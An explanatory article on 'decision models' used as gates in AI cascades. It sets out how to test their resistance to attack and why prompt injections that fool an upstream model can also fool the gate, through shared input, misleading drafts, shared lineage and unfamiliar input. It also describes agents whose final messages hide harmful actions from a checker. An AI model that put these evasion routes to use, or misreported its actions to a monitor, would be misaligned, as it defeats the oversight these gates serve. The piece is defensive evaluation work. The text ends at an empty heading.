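# Decision models as gates in multi-model systems, and their resistance to attacks that fool the models before them

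## What is a decision model, and where does it sit among other models?

A decision model is an AI model that reads an input together with a fixed set of questions and returns a probability for each permitted answer, instead of writing free text. Companies began to sell models under this name in September 2026, mostly for small judgments that automated systems make thousands of times a day, such as which department should get an email, whether an answer stays on topic, or whether a program may delete a file. A decision model serves as a gate when its probabilities determine what happens to another model's output. The surrounding software then accepts the output, blocks it, or escalates it to a stronger model or a person.

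Some gates are meant to save money, some to keep out harm, and many to do both. A gate can save money if it is right on average over ordinary requests, but to keep out harm it must also correctly judge text that someone wrote to get past it. Often that text has already got past another model.

### One support request, three models

Suppose a customer writes to a payments company that a third payout this week has failed with an error code. The customer adds that two contractors need their money by Friday and that the status page shows nothing wrong. The company first gives the message to a small, cheap language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The small model drafts a polite reply advising the customer to wait three working days.

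Before the reply goes out, the software sends both the message and the draft to a gate, with one question: does this reply solve the customer's problem? The gate returns 0.30. The developers have set the threshold, the score at which the system changes from one action to another, at 0.80. So the software discards the draft and hands the message to a large and expensive model, which looks up the error code and writes a better answer. At a score of 0.92 the cheap draft would have gone out and the large model would never have run. (The scores are only illustrative.)

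Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. It tries cheaper models first and passes a request to stronger ones only when a gate's score shows that they are needed. Each stage is a tier, and the model whose output the gate judges is the upstream model. The savings come from the easy requests, which stop at the first tier. The customer's own words go into all three models, including the gate.

### How a decision model answers

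The payout message comes from a real test described in Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from a third-party site. The test gave the message to Jev, a decision model from the start-up TypeSafe AI, along with four questions. When asked which team should handle the message, Jev gave billing a probability of 0.97, ahead of technical, account and sales. It gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. The last question was how frustrated the customer was, on a scale of calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry. Jev gave "frustrated" 0.66, and the average over the scale was 2.34, counting calm as 0 and angry as 3. All four answers arrived in 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that writes text, took 1.38 seconds to answer the same questions, and a program would still have to parse its sentences.

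Those four questions cover the three types that Jev accepts. The *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation calls them Choice (pick an option from a list), Score (place the input on a graded scale) and Noul (give the probability, from 0 to 1, that a statement is true). A Choice can offer up to 255 options and a Score can have 2 to 10 levels, according to *Jev vs ChatGPT for Classification, Routing and AI Agents*, a guide from PromptQL, a company that builds on such models.

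The speed comes from skipping the writing. A text generator runs its network again for every token of its reply, each run depending on the tokens before it. A decision model, as Abnormal AI's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* describes it, often reads the input and every question in a single forward pass, one trip through the network's layers, and generates no tokens at all. An answer therefore costs about as much as reading the input. The standard way to get probabilities out of such a pass is to compute a raw number z for each permitted answer and then convert these numbers so that they add up to one:

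p(answer i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Whether Jev does exactly this is unknown. The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions* reports that TypeSafe has not disclosed the details of Jev's architecture, and that some observers suspect it is built on an openly available language model.

The formula makes the probabilities of the listed answers add up to one, even if the right answer is not among them. If a developer lists only billing, shipping and technical support, the model will assign a legal threat to one of the three, perhaps with a high score. For this reason OpenAI, which sells a competing product, recommends a fallback option such as "other", according to TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026).

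TypeSafe answers each question separately, and its documentation advises developers to split a broad judgment into narrow ones and combine the results in ordinary code. This seems to help in practice. The Tech Trenches newsletter *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* describes one engineer's test of Jev on 130 hand-written shell commands (typed instructions to a computer), in which splitting the question cut false alarms from 14.5% to 1.8%. The test set is small, and the engineer built it himself.

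Because Jev chooses from a closed list of answers, it cannot return a label that is not on the list or a reply that breaks the program reading it. In that narrow sense, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), is right to claim in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't" hallucinate. Jev can still pick the wrong label, as Tom's Hardware points out in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*. The article adds that Jev can answer the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning, and can be fooled by adversarial attacks. According to Tech Trenches, TypeSafe itself lists unreliable counting, lower accuracy on questions that need several steps, and drift when the input contains a lot of irrelevant material.

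The closed format is useful for most purposes because nobody can talk the model into writing something outrageous. It is much less useful for a gate, because an attacker only needs the gate to answer "safe" instead of "unsafe", and the format has to allow both answers.

### Two things that share a name

Gates between models predate the products now on sale. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford University published FrugalGPT, a method for reducing the cost of using commercial language models. Their cascade sent a question to a cheap model, then used a small scoring model, trained for the task, to predict whether the answer was correct. If the score cleared a threshold, the cascade stopped; otherwise it sent the question to the next, more expensive model. Chen and his colleagues reported that the cascade could match the accuracy of the best single model, GPT-4 at the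 time, at up to 98% lower cost.

The scorer in a system like FrugalGPT is a decision module, the component in a research cascade that determines whether to stop or escalate. It is usually a small trained language model. Developers train it on examples of a given task, and it can assess only whether an answer to that task looks good enough.

A decision model in the commercial sense takes any question that a developer can phrase in plain language, without task-specific training. Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the methods behind ChatGPT, announced Jev in mid-September 2026, and TypeSafe opened it to everyone on 21 September. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model. In *What is Jev?*, Kumari (2026) traces the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgment (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). TypeSafe calls its training method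 Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, and The Indian Express reports that the method uses only synthetic data.

Both kinds of decision model can serve as a gate because they return a number that software compares with a threshold, but a result about one is only indirect evidence about the other. A module trained on a single task may have learned shallow cues of that task. A general decision model was trained on far more varied text, and it also follows questions written in ordinary language, which gives an attacker another target.

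OpenAI followed TypeSafe within weeks. It released its Decisions API (an interface through which programs call the service) as a limited preview on 29 September, a public beta on 6 October and a general release on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). The service runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's language models, and takes both images and text. Its question types are nearly the same as TypeSafe's: predicate for yes or no, choice, and score. A request can hold up to 400 questions. Mynavi News also mentions decision models from Perplexity and Cloudflare, and reports that two versions of Jev held the top two places among decision models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week to 21 October.

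Prices are low enough to make more checks worthwhile. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and OpenAI's Decisions API costs $0.10, and neither company charges for output. A thousand checks of a 1,000-token message would cost about four cents with Jev and ten with OpenAI.

Most of the speed figures come from the sellers, so they need more care. Almeida gives 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev, while Jevals measured medians of 440 to 480, near the slow end of that range. OpenAI says its API is up to ten times faster than the same model called through its ordinary text interface. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, relaying TechCrunch, quotes the head of OpenAI's API, Nikunj Handa, as saying delays in some tasks fell from 1–3 seconds to 100–180 milliseconds.

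Anyone can also run a decision model on their own machines, because some developers have released their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One such model is decider-2b, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B-Base with 1.9 billion parameters. In *Decisions Are All You Need*, a post for the data company Snowflake, Reini measured a median of 103 milliseconds per decision and a cost of about $0.025 per thousand decisions in batches. Jev would cost the same at roughly 600 tokens a decision, so the open model is not obviously cheaper. Decider-2b got 175 of 231 test decisions right, but only 63 of the 111 hard ones.

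Laya is another open model. Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* compared it with decider-2b, Jev and others, and found that Laya's agreement with the reference labels fell from 95.31% on broad banking topics to 81.67% on closely related payment requests. Reversing or shuffling the list of labels changed 4 of Laya's 60 answers on the harder task, but none of Jev's or decider-2b's. The test involved no attack, so the four changes are a little worrying for anyone who would use Laya as a gate.

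### Where a gate can stand

The same decision model can do quite different work depending on where a developer puts it, and the cost of a mistake differs too.

In a cascade, the gate decides whether a quick answer is good enough. Snowflake's *Thinking Fast and Slow* builds a help desk this way. The software finds the three support articles closest to a customer's question, and the decision model either picks one to send to the customer or declines. If it declines, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, writes a reply. With decider-2b as the decision model, the complete answer took a median of 78 milliseconds when it picked an article, against 1,424 for always asking Sonnet. On another question, decider-2b declined in all 15 trials even though a suitable article was available, and the answer took 1,649 milliseconds, practically no faster than asking Sonnet directly. The test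 used only three synthetic questions, so it is weak evidence about accuracy, but it does show the effect of each kind of error. A gate that is too cautious loses the time saved, while one that isn't cautious enough sends the customer a poor answer that a better model would have caught.

A gate can also check a finished output before it reaches anyone. Reini's two typical questions are whether a refund follows the policy text and whether the agent's answer stayed on topic. The output may come from the company's strongest model, which leaves no better model to escalate to, so the gate can only release the text, block it or ask a person. Almeida advertises Jev for this use and also for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Since the sellers present these models as security components, it is fair to judge them as such.

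The riskiest place for a gate is in front of an action. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, send messages or move money, and a gate can approve or refuse each step before it happens. Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses a classifier to judge whether commands are safe. ETV Bharat's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (2026) quotes a Vercel engineer who said that replacing an OpenAI model with Jev gave results 5 to 18 times faster and more accurate. Tech Trenches adds that Vercel published neither the accuracy measure nor the test set, so the speed claim is more useful than the accuracy claim. A help desk can apologize for a poor reply, but a deleted database or a completed transfer often can't be undone, so the same false-accept rate (the share of bad cases that a gate lets through) can be tolerable in a help desk and reckless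 for an agent.

A router, which is easy to confuse with a gate, chooses a model before any answer exists. It predicts from the request alone whether the cheap model can handle it. A gate reads the cheap model's answer, so it has more evidence and can catch failures that nobody could have predicted from the request, but by then the system has already paid for that answer. PromptQL's comparison of Jev with ChatGPT lists typical small decisions, including whether a prompt needs the expensive model, which is a question for a router, and whether an agent may delete a certain file, which is a question for a gate. Jev can answer both, and a model's place in the system determines whether it is a router or a gate.

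### From a score to an action

A decision model returns a number, and the application's code compares it with a threshold to decide whether to block something. PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* makes the application responsible for thresholds, review queues, records and access control. In an example from Tom's Hardware, a program asks whether a customer wants a refund and goes on to the next step only if Jev's confidence exceeds 85%. According to PromptQL, TypeSafe suggests starting with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5.

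Round numbers like these are convenient, but the right threshold depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning a harmful action that goes through, and B the cost of a needless block. Letting the action through has an expected cost of p × M, since it costs M with probability p and nothing otherwise. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when

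p × M > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + M).

If a miss costs as much as a needless block, the threshold is 0.5. If a fraudulent payout costs $990 (M) and a needless block costs $10 (B) in staff time and annoyance, the threshold is B/(M + B) = 10/1,000, or 0.01. The gate should stop a payout once its chance of fraud reaches 1%, even though 99 in 100 payouts with that score are honest. A rule that allowed any payout the model was 90% sure was safe would accept up to a 10% chance of fraud, ten times the threshold.

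A third option is to escalate the payout to a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs $1 and the reviewer is always right, which is an optimistic assumption. Letting a payout through without review is then cheapest only when p × $990 is below $1, or p is below about 0.001. Blocking it without review is cheapest only when (1 − p) × $10 is below $1, or p is above 0.9. Everything in between goes to the reviewer. If many ordinary payouts score above 0.001, the queue soon becomes too long to read properly, and PromptQL warns that reviewers rubber-stamp a queue that is too wide.

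All of this treats the model's score as the true probability, which is right only if the model is calibrated. A calibrated model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so answers given 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Suppose a gate gives a group of payouts a fraud score of 0.005, but 3% of them are fraudulent. The rule lets them all through, at an expected loss of 0.03 × $990, or almost $30 per payout, whereas blocking them all would have cost less than $10 each.

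In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), the software company Verne tested how well Jev's stated probabilities matched its accuracy when sorting messages into 77 categories. Answers with a stated probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, so their error rate of 2.5% is more than the rule allows at a threshold of 0.01. Answers with a stated probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. This is one company's test on one task, and sorting messages is not the same as spotting fraud, but the results suggest that nobody should use these scores in the formula without checking them first.

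Islam also tried to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides each raw number z by one constant before the conversion into probabilities. The constant is the one that best fits a set of labelled examples. With 50 labels, this cut Jev's calibration error by a third. Verifying a strict threshold takes many more labels. Even if a developer checks 300 randomly chosen accepted cases and finds none harmful, the true rate of harmful cases among those accepted could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

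The repair has another limit that matters more for security. On a yes/no question, dividing by a constant changes the scores but not their order, so a harmful message that scored as safer than an honest one before the repair still does afterwards.

### When somebody chooses the inputs

Calibration describes a model's average behaviour over some population of inputs. A gate can be perfectly calibrated on last month's support messages and still be wrong about every message from one person who has found its weak spot, because that person's messages are not a random sample of last month's. The threshold rule then relies on a score that is no longer an accurate probability for those messages.

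Security research has several terms for attacks and for the access an attacker has to a model. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as text in a customer's message or in a web page that an agent opens. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or revises with knowledge of the defence. In a white-box setting, the attacker can inspect the models' internals, such as their weights. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

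Anyone can download decider-2b or Laya and study a copy, so a gate built on either must account for white-box attackers. Jev and the Decisions API run on their makers' servers, which appears to limit attackers to black-box access, with little feedback if they learn only whether a message got through. But PromptQL notes that every account uses the same Jev weights, with no fine-tuning for individual customers. An attacker can therefore open an account and get full probabilities from the same model that guards another company's system. A million attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $42. The attacker would still not know the exact wording of the other company's questions or its threshold.

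## What would count as resisting an attack, and how is it measured?

A gate's resistance to attack should be measured by its conditional false-accept rate, which is the share of attacks it lets through among those that have already fooled the upstream model. Many attacks fail against the upstream model, and missing those does no harm because the model's output is harmless anyway. So if a seller reports that a gate catches 95% of attacks, whether the missed 5% had fooled the upstream model can matter more for security than the 95% figure itself.

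In symbols, let U mean that an attack fools the upstream model, and A that the gate accepts the result. Then

P(U and A) = P(U) × P(A given U).

The left-hand side is the share of attacks that do damage, and the last factor is the conditional false-accept rate. A published detection rate gives only P(A), the chance that the gate accepts an attack of any kind. Substituting P(A) for P(A given U) is correct if the gate's misses are independent of the upstream model's failures. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that people who recommend stacking safeguards usually base their case on how different the parts look, without measuring whether the parts fail together.

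### Ten thousand requests

A hypothetical service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks. Twenty of the attacks fool the upstream model. The table compares two gates for this service. Each misses 5 of the 100 attacks and blocks 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless requests. They differ only in which five attacks they miss.

| | Misses unrelated to upstream failures | All misses among upstream failures |
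|---|---|---|
| Attacks the gate misses | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Harmless requests it blocks | 198 of 9,900 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Attacks that get past both models | about 1 | 5 |
| Conditional false-accept rate | 5% | 25% |

One gate lets through five times as much damage as the other, even though they have the same detection rate and accuracy. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because a gate that accepted everything would classify 9,900 requests correctly (99%), more than the 9,797 that each of these gates gets right.

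Each gate blocks 293 requests, of which only 95 (32%) are attacks. A person who reviews the blocked requests will see about two harmless customers for every attacker. If attacks were ten times rarer, attacks would make up less than 5% of the blocked requests, even with no change in the gate.

An overall miss rate of 5% limits the conditional rate to between zero and 25%. It is zero if all five misses fall among the 80 attacks that had failed anyway, and 25% (5/20) if they all fall among the 20 that fooled the upstream model. The upper limit rises as the upstream model improves. If only 5 of the 100 attacks fooled it, the gate could miss all five and still detect 95% of attacks overall.

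Researchers often describe the overlap with a correlation. Let p₁ be the share of attacks that fool the upstream model, p₂ the share that the gate misses, and ρ the correlation between the two kinds of failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that gets past both as

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.05, the first term is the 1% joint failure rate that independence predicts. A joint rate of 5% requires a correlation of 0.46, the highest value these two rates allow, and means that every miss falls on an attack that worked. Because 0.46 can look moderate, a plain count of joint failures is harder to misread.

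A gap of this kind appears in real data. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) asked several language models to judge which of 1,119 proposed agent actions to stop. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. When one missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The two judges worked side by side, not as an upstream model and its gate, and nobody was adapting attacks to them, so the result shows only that multiplying miss rates can greatly underestimate how often both models miss.

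Lowering a gate's own miss rate may not help it catch attacks that fool the models before it. Yang also tested a set of hand-written rules, and adding more rules cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

In other cases the overall miss rate is a fair guide to the conditional rate. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured something very close to the conditional rate for prompt-injection detectors, which are classifiers that screen text before a model reads it. He ran 210 injections hidden in documents against two small Qwen models from Alibaba, and 41% and 43% of them worked. The two larger detectors let through between 53% and 68% of the working attacks. Those rates are very high, but they are close to the same detectors' miss rates over all 210 injections, about 56% and 68%. The detectors were no worse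 on the attacks that worked than on the ones that failed, perhaps partly because nobody had designed the injections to beat a detector and a model together. The overall rate is only sometimes a fair guide, so a buyer has to measure the conditional rate directly.

### A test protocol

The tester starts by sending every attack to the upstream model with no gate behind it, and records which ones succeed before looking at any gate score. Where possible, a program should check for the effect the attacker wanted, such as a payment to the wrong account. Otherwise a person or another model has to grade the outputs, which adds errors. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the grading model changed its verdict in 4.7% of repeated identical calls. It also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader judged most of those 240 to be successful attacks. Treating the refusals as failed attacks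 would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences.

These recorded successes are the only proper test cases for the conditional rate. A ready-made collection of bad outputs is not a substitute, because a gate that does well on another model's mistakes may do poorly on those of the model it guards. Han (2026) makes this point about gates in general in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. He adds that the problem grows with each gate added in sequence, because the wrong answers that pass the first gate tend to be ones that such gates find hard to catch. In one of his calculations, half of the original answers are wrong and each gate accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the gates err independently, 0.24% of the answers that pass five of them are wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts, the figure is 4.7%, about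 twenty times as high. Han has checked the theory only on simulated data, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Next, the tester runs the gate on the recorded successes, at the threshold that the real system will use. Choosing the threshold afterwards would let the tester pick whichever value looks best. Measures that don't use a threshold can also mislead. Biswas used a language model as a detector, and on one kind of injection it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless document about 91% of the time. But the same detector missed 80.5% of those attacks at a threshold he had fixed earlier on ordinary prompts, because that threshold was wrong for this material.

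The tester must also decide how to count an escalation. One of Yang's judges asked for human review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4%, the best of the group, if those requests counted as catches, and an ordinary 9.8% if they counted as misses. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. In a cascade, escalated cases go to the strong model, so the tester can run that model on them and record the results. If they go to a person whom nobody has tested, the tester should report both miss rates.

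After attacking only the upstream model, the tester attacks the whole system, which requires a single input that makes the upstream model misbehave and also gets the gate's approval. The tester can't calculate the result from attacks on the separate parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old model. They attacked each safeguard separately and counted the harmful requests that got past all six, which predicted a success rate of 47%, but attacks on the assembled system succeeded 57% of the time. Safeguards that run in sequence can change what the later ones read, so the assembled system is a different target from its parts. A count for the whole system should also include escalated attacks that then fool the strong model.

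A gate that blocks everything has a conditional false-accept rate of zero, so that rate means little without the rate of false blocks at the same threshold. Testers should measure false blocks on the kind of material the gate will handle. Biswas set each detector's threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts, and one detector then blocked 40% of harmless emails and tables. Testers also need to measure false blocks on the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and at least one safeguard refused 60 of them. The assembled system refused 83. Ordinary customers would be refused less often, since these prompts were designed to be hard.

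Finally, the cascade should be compared with both the upstream model alone and the strong model alone. The first comparison shows what the gate adds. In the invented example, the upstream model alone lets 20 attacks succeed, and even the worse gate catches three quarters of those. The second comparison shows how much resistance is lost by not sending every request to the strong model. Suppose the strong model alone would be fooled by 3 of the same 100 attacks. The cascade with the worse gate lets 5 through, plus any escalated attacks that fool the strong model. A company that switched from the strong model to this cascade would save money but have more successful attacks, and comparing the cascade only with the upstream model would not reveal the increase.

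Reporting results for each part of the system separately helps to locate a failure. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) does this for cascades on clean and attacked inputs. In one configuration, the decision module's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 18.0% under attack. For a gate that runs on someone else's servers, testers should also log which model answered each call. Yang requested one model and got a different version in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the change was visible only in the log.

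### Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

Two gates can get the same score under this protocol and deserve quite different levels of trust, because the score depends on how hard the attacker tried.

The easiest test uses a fixed set of previously collected attacks. It is useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and a gate that fails it has a real problem, but passing shows only that the gate stops those attacks. In an extreme case from Alotaibi and Ahmed, a filter that flags improbable text blocked all 100 prompts from one attack method and none of the 100 from another, at the same threshold. A team that tested only the first method would have reported that the filter stopped every attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that reusing fixed sets is nevertheless common, and describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

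A transferred attack is an intermediate case. For instance, the tester might build an attack against the upstream model, then check whether the gate accepts it. If it does, the result is informative because the attack wasn't designed to fool the gate. A rejection is much weaker evidence of resistance, since a little extra effort might have been enough to fool the gate. In tests on cascades, Sun and colleagues found that transferred attacks did less damage than attacks built with full knowledge of the target.

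Transfer rates can also be high because the gates block nothing. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts through each of their safeguards, two of the safeguards failed on exactly the same prompts, a correlation of 1.000, because neither had blocked any prompts and both passed on whatever the unprotected model did. The protocol already includes a comparison with no gate, which prevents this result from being mistaken for a shared weakness.

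Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two on several defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The adaptive attackers had only black-box access.

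Adaptive tests support the strongest claims, but each shows only that a defence resisted a particular attacker with a particular budget. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one adaptive method got past a guard model, a classifier trained to spot harmful content, on 3% of attempts. A different method, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded on 19%. Anyone who claims resistance should therefore report the attacker's access, number of queries and method. A fair test of a gate built on Jev would give the attacker a Jev account, since any real attacker can open one. A test in which the attacker sees only "accepted" or "blocked" is easier to pass but less realistic.

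### How many attempts are enough?

A test that finds no failures only sets an upper limit, which is why 300 clean checks still leave room for a rate of about 1%. If a gate's true false-accept rate were p, its chance of stopping 300 independent attacks out of 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

A handy shortcut for this 95% limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

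For the conditional rate, only attacks that fooled the upstream model count as trials, and there are few of them. If one attack in five fools it, getting 300 trials takes about 1,500 attacks. The invented service had only 20 trials. Even with no misses in 20, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Five misses in 20 would give a 95% interval from about 9% to 49%, and one miss an interval from about 0.1% to 25%. These intervals overlap, so a test with 100 attacks could easily fail to tell the two gates in the table apart. Published work has the same problem. Yang found no joint misses in 129 cases when rules and a language model worked together, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and he rightly treats that figure as a bound.

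All of this assumes independent trials, which attack tests rarely provide. Testers usually try each harmful request on a list several times, but some requests get through easily and others almost never do. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, differences between requests accounted for about 69% of the variation in success. Two separate runs of the same attack on the same 100 requests, with no defence in place, had a correlation of 0.62. With that correlation, the standard correction for clustered samples treats three attempts on each of 100 requests as about 134 independent attempts instead of 300. If none of the attempts succeeded, the upper limit on the attack's success rate would be roughly 2.2%, more than double the limit for 300 independent attempts.

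*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more striking clean record. An automated attacker revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds, and one defence, ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If the trials were independent, that would put the leak rate below 0.02%. But this kind of attacker builds new attempts out of old ones, so the 15,000 may contain far fewer distinct ideas. The result is still impressive, but the 0.02% figure is too precise.

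The same question comes up from the attacker's side. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A gate could therefore pass the 300-trial test above and still lose to a patient attacker more often than not.

The 63% is only a reference point, because real attempts are not independent and the true chance can be higher or lower. Suppose an attack averages 1% because it always works on one task in 100 and never on the rest. An attacker who cares about one particular task still has only a 1% chance after 100 tries, but an attacker who will settle for any task can try all 100 and is certain to succeed. Resending the same text doesn't help if the gate always gives it the same score, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a much better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

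Limiting attempts helps less than it seems to if the attacker can practise on another copy of the gate and send only the attack that worked best to the real system. The most useful figure to report is the measured success rate per target after, say, 1, 10 and 100 tries, counting practice queries as tries.

### Good calibration on the wrong inputs

A gate that is well calibrated on ordinary requests still needs this testing, because an attacker can change the mix of inputs. Suppose 1,000 payout requests a month get a fraud score of 0.005 and five of them are fraudulent, so the gate is perfectly calibrated at that score. Then someone finds a wording that gets fraudulent requests the same score, and sends 200 of them. Of the 1,200 requests that now score 0.005, 205 are fraudulent, or 17%, although the model hasn't changed and last month's calibration report was accurate at the time. A payout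 threshold of 0.01 lets all 1,200 through.

Attacks are also too rare in most test sets to affect the usual calibration figures much. Biswas tested one detector on 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. The detector's calibration error over the whole set was only 0.062, but on the attacks alone, its scores differed from the correct answer of 1 by an average of 0.907. Because attacks made up only 7% of the cases, even completely wrong scores on all of them could add no more than about 0.07 to the overall error.

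Biswas describes the 0.907 as severe miscalibration, which is not quite right, because a perfectly calibrated detector could have a slightly larger error on the attacks alone. If a detector gave every document a score of 0.07, it would be perfectly calibrated on this set, where 7% of the documents are attacks, but its error on the attacks would be 0.93. His finding that the detectors are almost certain whenever they miss an attack needs similar care, because he set the three detectors' thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack they missed had to have a very low score. The more basic problem is that a perfectly calibrated gate can be unable to tell an attack from a harmless request.

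## Why can the attack that fools the first model fool the gate too?

An attack that fools the upstream model can fool the gate too because the two models rarely work independently. They often read the same text, and the gate also reads what the upstream model wrote. They may also be built from the same base model or trained on similar data. An attack can also fool the gate by giving it input unlike anything in its training data. More than one of these can apply at once.

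### Four routes to joint failure

In the payments company's cascade, the small model and the gate both read the customer's message, including any prompt injection it contains. In the same way, if a customer smudges a 1 on a paper form so that it looks like a 7, the clerk who types up the form enters a 7, and a colleague who checks the entry against the form misses the error because they see a 7 too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a test of ten guardrail models (classifiers that screen text for harmful content), describes attacks that made some of them stop classifying and start helping with the request. A decision model can't do that, since it writes no text, but similar confusion could push its answer from "unsafe" to "safe".

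The gate also treats the upstream model's output as evidence. If an attack has misled that model, it may write a fluent draft that presents the wrong action as correct and complete, and the gate may accept it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that language models acting as judges can accept an agent's own account of its work over the visible record.

Attackers can aim for this kind of misleading account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models through material that AI agents read, such as emails and code. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it, so a gate that read only that message would have had little evidence of the attack. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times in about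 272,000 attempts.

A model's mistakes can convince a checker even without an attacker. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to check answers that Qwen models of different sizes gave to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The rise levelled off among the three largest models. Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler errors. Part of the rise may come from harder problems, since those are where a stronger model still makes errors, and the checker probably finds them harder too.

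Operators who measure quality through the gate won't notice such misses. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the cheap model on corrected answers, which made it worse. The checker's verdicts implied an error rate of about 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single run from a small company, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

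Shared lineage is a different problem, because models with a common origin may have the same flaws and fail to catch each other's errors. Decider-2b is a version of a Qwen base model, so it may have inherited some of the same weaknesses as a Qwen model it guards. A company that writes its replies with GPT-6 Luna and checks them with OpenAI's Decisions API uses the same underlying model for both jobs. Nobody outside TypeSafe can say which models share Jev's ancestry.

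Finally, an attack can fool the gate with unfamiliar input. A decision model has to divide its probability among the permitted answers, even when the attack has produced a message or draft unlike any in its training. Small changes can matter too. In the guardrail test, ShieldGemma-2B was right only 48.6% of the time with a generic prompt, 20.7 percentage points below its best result with another prompt style. Qwen3Guard-8B did well with every style, so not every model has this weakness.

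### Direct attacks and indirect damage

An attack on the gate is direct if the attacker's input includes something meant to change the gate's answer. The damage is indirect if the attacker aims only at the upstream model, perhaps without knowing that a gate exists, and the gate then misjudges the altered output. A direct attack is harder because one input has to fool both the upstream model and the gate, while indirect damage takes no effort beyond the attack on the upstream model.

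Sun and colleagues point out that each stage of a cascade determines what the next stage receives. An attack on the small model alone therefore changes the gate's input too, and may make it unlike the answers the gate was trained on. But the corrupted answer may also look odd or incomplete, in which case the gate escalates it and the strong model corrects it. They give this as a reason why attacks on a single component can fail against a whole cascade.

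A tester can separate the two effects by swapping one of the gate's inputs. Suppose the gate accepts a bad draft that a hostile message produced. The tester replaces the hostile message with a harmless one that makes the same request, keeps the bad draft, and runs the gate again. If the gate still accepts the draft, the draft alone was enough to fool it, and the damage was indirect. If it rejects the draft, the hostile message was affecting the gate directly. Developers need to know which effect they are dealing with because hiding the customer's message from the gate would stop only the direct one.

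### The mathematics of correlated checks

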